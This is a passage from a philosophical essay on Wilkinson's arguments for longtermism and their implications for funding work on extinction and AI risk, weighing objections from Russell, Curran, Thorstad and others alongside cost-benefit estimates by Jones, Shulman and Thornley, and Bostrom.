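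This version of the argument relies on what is good for individuals, so it fails if there is a ceiling on how good a life can be for the person who lives it. Wilkinson calls Personal Timidity absurd in the paper, but in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name HaydenW, he found it "at least a little plausible" that individuals should have bounded utility functions. He denied that this was plausible for morality.

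However, Wilkinson could avoid the problem by making the difference between okay and great lives small. If a great life contains one more happy day than an okay one, a fantastic life needs only 1,001 more, less than three years' worth. A ceiling on the value of a life would hardly rule that out. The present people would then give up only one happy day each, but In-Principle Longtermism doesn't require them to give up more.

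### Ancient Egypt

Both of these arguments assume that Okay Present, Great Future is sometimes the better outcome. Wilkinson's last argument derives this from other principles. One is Anonymity, which the discussion of person-affecting views has already covered. The others are:

- **Prospect Separability:** the ranking of two options stays the same if we add the same background events to both, provided that the value of those events is statistically independent of both options.
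- **Solipsist's Pareto:** if the same single person is the only one who exists in two outcomes, the first is at least as good as the second exactly when that person is at least as well off in it.
- **Stochastic Dominance:** an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some.

The case for Prospect Separability comes from an old objection to ranking outcomes by average well-being. Under that ranking, whether it is good to have a child depends on whether the child will raise the average for everyone who has ever lived, and so partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. But discoveries in Egyptology surely shouldn't affect this decision, and it seems they shouldn't affect whether we take a gamble today either.

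Prospect Separability, Anonymity and Solipsist's Pareto together imply that an outcome's value is the sum of some measure of each person's well-being. Okay Present, Great Future is then better whenever both outcomes have the same number of people and most of them live in the future. A person-affecting critic can avoid this conclusion by rejecting Anonymity. If they also deny that Okay Present, Great Future is ever better, they avoid Wilkinson's other two arguments about risk, but they still face the circle of three outcomes.

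### How the background favours the gamble

Wilkinson's appendix illustrates the argument with one present person and 1,001 future people, counting 1 for each great life and 0 for each okay one. The option Great Present, Okay Future scores 1 for certain. The gamble scores 1,001 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, so it gives 1.001 great lives on average. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, because Great Present, Okay Future is more likely to score at least 1, but only the gamble can score 1,001.

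Suppose both options also include an independent background, such as the value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt, and that we are extremely uncertain about it. Wilkinson models this uncertainty with a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Its scale is above 1,000,000, so the background's value is on average more than a million great lives away from zero.

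For any target total, one sure extra life makes the difference only if the background would otherwise fall short by one life or less. Winning the gamble makes the difference if the shortfall is anything up to 1,001 lives. The background is so spread out that a shortfall of 1,000 is almost exactly as likely as a shortfall of 1. Winning is therefore about 1,001 times as likely as the sure life to make the difference, and the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000. So the gamble is slightly more likely than the sure life to reach the target. Stochastic Dominance then implies that the gamble is better with the background added, and Prospect Separability implies that it is also better without the background.

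The advantage is extremely small. With a scale of 1,000,000, the gamble's lead at every target is less than one in a billion.

The appendix contains a mistake here, though it doesn't affect the result. For a target *b* between 0 and 1, the printed simplification doesn't follow from the line before it. If *s* is the scale, the gamble's lead should be:

−0.999 + 0.4995e^(−*b*/*s*) + 0.5e^((*b*−1)/*s*) − 0.0005e^((*b*−1001)/*s*)

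When *s* is 1,000,000, this is about one in four billion, but the printed formula gives almost a half. For targets between 1 and 1,001, the appendix relies on a lower bound that is negative near 1, although the true lead is also positive there.

Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* shows that the usual form of that principle fails when some outcomes are incomparable or infinitely valuable. The appendix avoids this problem because all its outcomes are on one finite scale.

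### How much Separability can support

The argument only needs it to be possible to be this uncertain about ancient Egypt, because Prospect Separability requires the same ranking with or without that background uncertainty. The argument therefore depends mostly on that principle. A risk-averse critic could say that the gamble is better for someone who already faces enormous uncertainty, because one sure life would barely reduce their risk, but worse for someone who faces none. The drawback is that ancient Egypt would then matter to our decision.

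Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, uses the example of the ancient Indus Valley to argue that this critic has a further problem. While the critic is uncertain about what happened there, they must prefer the gamble, even though they know they would stop preferring it once they learned what had happened, whatever it was. Russell traces this objection to a principle he calls Negative Reflection: if, whatever we learned, one option wouldn't be better than another, it isn't better now. But Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, lists a result that Negative Reflection and Stochastic Dominance together imply that fanaticism is false, so a fanatic cannot safely rely on Negative Reflection.

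The Egypt argument also proves much more than longtermism. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that Prospect Separability and Stochastic Dominance imply fanaticism and almost all the verdicts of expected value theory. Anyone who would rather save ten people for certain than take an even chance of saving nine or twelve must reject one of his premises. So even mildly risk-averse people have a reason to doubt the argument, and that reason has nothing to do with the far future.

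Russell raises a deeper problem. If Separability applies to every background, including those that aren't independent of our options, it contradicts Stochastic Dominance, given transitivity. His proof uses a lottery that creates *W* happy lives, where *W* is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Two other lotteries, X and Y, also depend on a bonus coin:

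| | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original lottery | *W* | *W* |
| X | 1 | 2*W* − 1 |
| Y | 2*W* − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2*W* | 2*W* |

X gives 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. At each probability, X gives one life fewer than the original lottery, and so does Y. By Stochastic Dominance, the original is therefore better than either. Unrestricted Separability then implies that two copies of the original, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there. But both combinations create exactly 2*W lives however the coins land.

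Wilkinson avoids the contradiction by restricting Separability to independent backgrounds, which excludes this case because X and Y depend on the same coins. Russell doubts that we can trust our intuitions about distant events once we know the general principle is false. Wilkinson replies that independent backgrounds are special. Once we learn how such a background turned out, we face the original two options with the same amount added to every outcome. If that amount never changes the ranking, he argues, we can rank the options without knowing it. A critic who believes in a ceiling will deny that adding the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, because it may bring some outcomes closer to the ceiling.

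Russell also describes a way to keep unrestricted Separability and reject fanaticism. We could put separate ceilings on the value of nearby and distant events, and add the two values. Distant events would then never affect how we rank our options here. But once the value of events in a distant galaxy was close to its ceiling, no improvement there could make up for a large loss nearby. It would therefore matter where people lived, which violates Anonymity.

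## What follows for work on extinction and AI risk

Wilkinson never mentions artificial intelligence. His examples of work for the far future are strengthening healthcare systems and campaigning against nuclear weapons. He says better healthcare could make pandemics rarer, stop a very disruptive one from bringing down nations, and stop the most lethal kind from killing everyone. But most of his results compare futures with equal numbers of people, so they don't directly apply to acts that change how many people will live.

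### Futures with more people

Wilkinson extends his results with a principle called Benign Excellent Addition. Under this principle, if a change would improve an outcome, then making that change and also adding one person with an extremely good life produces a result at least as good as the original outcome. Wilkinson allows that adding such a person may not make things better, but thinks it would be counterintuitive if it made them worse.

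As before, the number in front of the semicolon is the present person's well-being, and the others belong to future people.

1. Compare (1; 0, 0) with (0; 1, 0.5), which has different future people. By Anonymity and Same-Person Pareto, the second is better, because we can rearrange its levels as (1; 0.5, 0).
2. Raise the 0.5 to 1. By Same-Person Pareto, (0; 1, 1) is better than (0; 1, 0.5).
3. Add a third future person with a great life. By Benign Excellent Addition, (0; 1, 1, 1) is at least as good as (0; 1, 0.5).
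4. By transitivity, (0; 1, 1, 1) is better than (1; 0, 0).

Wilkinson extends the circle of three outcomes and his arguments about risk in a similar way, so a critic can't avoid them just by pointing out that whatever improves the future will also make it more populous.

### Whether the results reach extinction

Wilkinson concludes that it is also hard to deny, on moral grounds alone, that reducing the risk of extinction can be valuable. This conclusion goes further than his comparisons, in all of which future people exist whichever option we choose. His results therefore apply to acts that improve later lives and also add to their number, but they don't show that extinction is bad merely because nobody would come after us. He says that his separability argument leaves open whether adding lives is ever an improvement.

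His principles do apply to extinction if we take them one step further than he does. Suppose that a life at 0.9 is good enough for Benign Excellent Addition to apply. Ann is the last person who will ever live, and her well-being is 1. If we raise her to 1.1 and add Ben at 0.9, the principle implies that the result is at least as good. By Anonymity, it is also at least as good if Ann has 0.9 and Ben has 1.1. If we then raise Ben to 1.2, the result is better than the original outcome, so Ann's loss is worth bearing for the sake of somebody who would otherwise never exist. Replacing Anonymity with Same-Number Comparability would still let us show that some such sacrifice is an improvement.

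A critic can avoid this conclusion by rejecting Benign Excellent Addition. Setiya holds that an extra good life makes the world neither better nor worse. He must mean that the worlds with and without the extra person are often incomparable. They can't be equally good whatever that person's well-being, because Same-Person Pareto implies that the world is better if the person has a better life. Setiya can then agree that adding Ben doesn't make the world worse, but deny that Ann at 1.1 with Ben at 0.9 is *at least as good* as Ann alone at 1. Wilkinson's defence of the principle supports only the claim that adding an excellent life doesn't make the world worse.

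This matters for AI because an AI disaster might kill everyone, or it might leave humanity to survive for a very long time in a badly governed world, for example if a small group used AI to take power permanently. Work to prevent the second outcome would improve life for whoever lives in the future, and Wilkinson's results apply directly to that work. People who are neutral about extra lives still have a strong reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill the billions of people now alive.

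### Better outcomes and what we ought to do

These results all concern which outcomes or prospects are better. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) grants for the sake of argument that work on the far future usually does more good in expectation. She argues that if we doubt that many small claims can together outweigh a large one, we should also doubt that we ought to do this work, or even that it is permissible.

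In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either treat ten patients, who will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly survive with it, or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and his donation would halve that risk. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment, but it would reduce each person's risk of death by only 5 in 10 million.

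Curran's argument for favouring the patients starts from a different case. A driverless train is about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but this will make the passengers late. It seems she must stop the train however many passengers there are. Some moral theories explain this by never adding up different people's complaints. Others add up complaints only when they are serious enough compared with the largest complaint on the other side, so saving ten people from quadriplegia can outweigh saving one from death.

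But a risk of death seems more serious than being late. Curran's test is whether someone may refuse to bear the smaller burden when bearing it would spare another person the larger one. Harry sees a child choking across the road, and if he crosses, there is a very small risk that a vehicle will kill him. Curran thinks he has to cross. By this test, a tiny risk of death is too small a complaint to compete with near-certain death.

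The objection that we should think about the people who would actually die, not about everyone's small risk, would be stronger if each of the 100 million faced a separate risk. We could then expect about fifty more of them to die without the research, and each would have as strong a complaint as one of the patients. But the AI catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody. It will almost certainly kill nobody whatever Arthur does, so he can't tell the patients that he is letting them die because he expects to save fifty others.

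This argument is open to doubt. Suppose the ten patients come from the same 100 million people, and Arthur has to decide before anyone knows who will fall ill. Each person has a 1 in 10 million chance of being a patient, so the research would improve their chance of survival five times as much as the treatment would, and everyone would want him to fund it. Curran could answer that once the patients are ill, they have a claim on Arthur that nobody else has. She admits that her reasoning would also count against much ordinary work on natural disasters, and that some readers will see this as a reason to allow aggregation. She suspects that no moral theory can both require us to save the man on the track and allow us to work on catastrophic risks.

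Wilkinson's results can't settle this dispute. Someone could accept all his principles, agree that funding the research is better, and still think that Arthur must treat the patients, just as someone could think it would be better to let the train run on but that the bystander must stop it. Curran doesn't rely on a person-affecting view, since she assumes that future people have the same kind of claim to our help as people alive today.

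Greaves and MacAskill base their deontic version of longtermism on the size of the stakes. They think that, under the conditions they set, we ought to choose one of the best options when some are enormously better than the rest. This may persuade people who believe a large enough total benefit can override the claims of a few, but not someone who thinks no number of late passengers could justify letting the man die. The stakes in Arthur's choice are high only if we add up 100 million tiny benefits, which that person won't accept as a reason to let him die.

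### How much the future is worth saving

David Thorstad takes the factual route that Wilkinson recommends. In *The Scope of Longtermism*, he argues that longtermism holds in few of the decisions we face. The larger a long-term effect would be, the less likely any given act is to have it, and he thinks this likelihood usually falls quickly enough that huge effects add little to an act's expected value. Good and bad effects we can't foresee also tend to cancel out. He allows some exceptions, such as the search for dangerous asteroids.

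Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) challenges the value of reducing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Suppose there is a 20% risk of extinction in every century, and each century we survive is equally valuable. Humanity would then survive four centuries on average. If we removed all the risk from this century but none from later ones, the average would rise to five. If the risk were 50% per century, the average would rise from one to two. Either way we gain the value of one century, which is far less than longtermists usually suppose. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023), Thorstad adds that longtermists often neglect how populations change over time and so overestimate how many people will live.

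Curran finds Thorstad's case convincing, but Wilkinson thinks Richard Chappell answers it persuasively in *X-risk agnosticism* (2023), by arguing that we shouldn't be confident the risk will stay high. Suppose we think that humanity, if it survives this century, has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming safe enough to last another 10,000 centuries. That possibility alone adds 100 centuries to what survivors can expect, so removing a 20% risk now would gain at least 20 centuries instead of one. But to last 10,000 centuries on average, humanity would have to reduce its risk to about 1 in 10,000 per century, and Thorstad doubts that we have good evidence for such a fall. Chappell and Thorstad therefore disagree about how likely the risk is to fall that far and stay there.

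Even if the future is enormously valuable, preventing extinction may not be the best way to improve it. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue this in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025). They find that in standard population models, other interventions also have lasting benefits, and some are at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. For example, if each generation is a fixed multiple of the one before, saving enough children to make the next generation 1% larger makes every later generation 1% larger too. This adds about as many future lives in expectation as raising humanity's chance of survival from 99% to 100%. The comparison assumes that extra lives are good, so the dispute is among longtermists about what to fund.

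### AI safety for people now alive

Much of the case for AI safety doesn't depend on the value of the far future. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million would save, in expectation, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, including about 330 Americans. US policymakers commonly value a life at about $10 million, so saving those 330 would be worth $3.3 billion.

Some experts think the risk is far greater than one in a million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean estimates were above 10%. These figures are personal judgements, and they don't measure how much of the risk any particular programme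 would remove.

Shulman and Thornley (2025), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate what a government programme could achieve against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together. They expect their proposed measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce by at least 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount at 7% a year for ten years, which gives a benefit of $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive in 2025.

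The figure of 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement rather than a derived estimate. They ask us to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and they expect AI safety and governance to cost at most $10 billion. On their other assumptions, the AI work would be worth its cost to living Americans even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 50,000.

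Curran's objection still applies when the beneficiaries are already alive, as the 100 million people in her example are. But it has less force against a large public programme than against Arthur's donation. The programme would cost about $1,200 per American over the decade and reduce each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800. Each person therefore has a fairly substantial claim in its favour, and nobody has to die to fund it, unless the government takes the money from treatments that would have saved particular patients.

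Jones considers AI alone and gives no weight to future generations in his main calculation. He assumes a 1% risk that AI will kill everyone at the end of a decade. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for ten years, which lowers it to 0.67%.

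The figure is so large because people value their lives so highly compared with a year's income. Jones values the remaining life of an average American ten years from now at about 120 years' income. Eliminating the removable risk of 0.5% is therefore worth about 0.6 of a year's income to each person. To test roughly whether any spending is worthwhile, Jones multiplies this by the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, 0.5, and by the ten years available. The result is 3, and spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. If the total risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and it would be best to spend nothing.

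Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. No one has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces extinction risk, so these results are only as reliable as his guesses about it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't give the exact right number, but that it is far above current spending.

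Counting the far future would increase these amounts. If Jones gives weight to just one future generation as large as the present population, the best amount to spend in his main calculation rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Counting the far future also supports some projects that would do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation.

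### When to build superintelligence

If we count only people now alive, we may have reason to spend heavily on safety, but we may also have reason to build advanced AI soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching it increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

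This limit depends heavily on the medical benefits. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. The calculation also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40 years, and many people would refuse to gamble their lives on those terms. If we apply the degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics to the same simple choice, the limit falls only to about 93%.

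We could also delay launching AI to make it safer. In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. Suppose the risk from AI is 10%, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A year's delay would then reduce the risk by one percentage point while 2.5% of people died of other causes, so launching immediately is best in this model. If the risk were 50%, waiting about nine years would be best, until the risk had fallen to about 19%.

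Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished AI system. He therefore suggests building the system quickly, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by driving development into secret military programmes, and says his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

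These calculations are uncomfortable for anyone who rejects longtermism because they think only present people count. They can still support spending a great deal on AI safety, but if Bostrom is right about the medical benefits, they have much less reason to support a long delay. The people who die during a delay are alive now, while the benefits of a safer launch would extend to every later generation. Bostrom's earlier work, which gave weight to future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.
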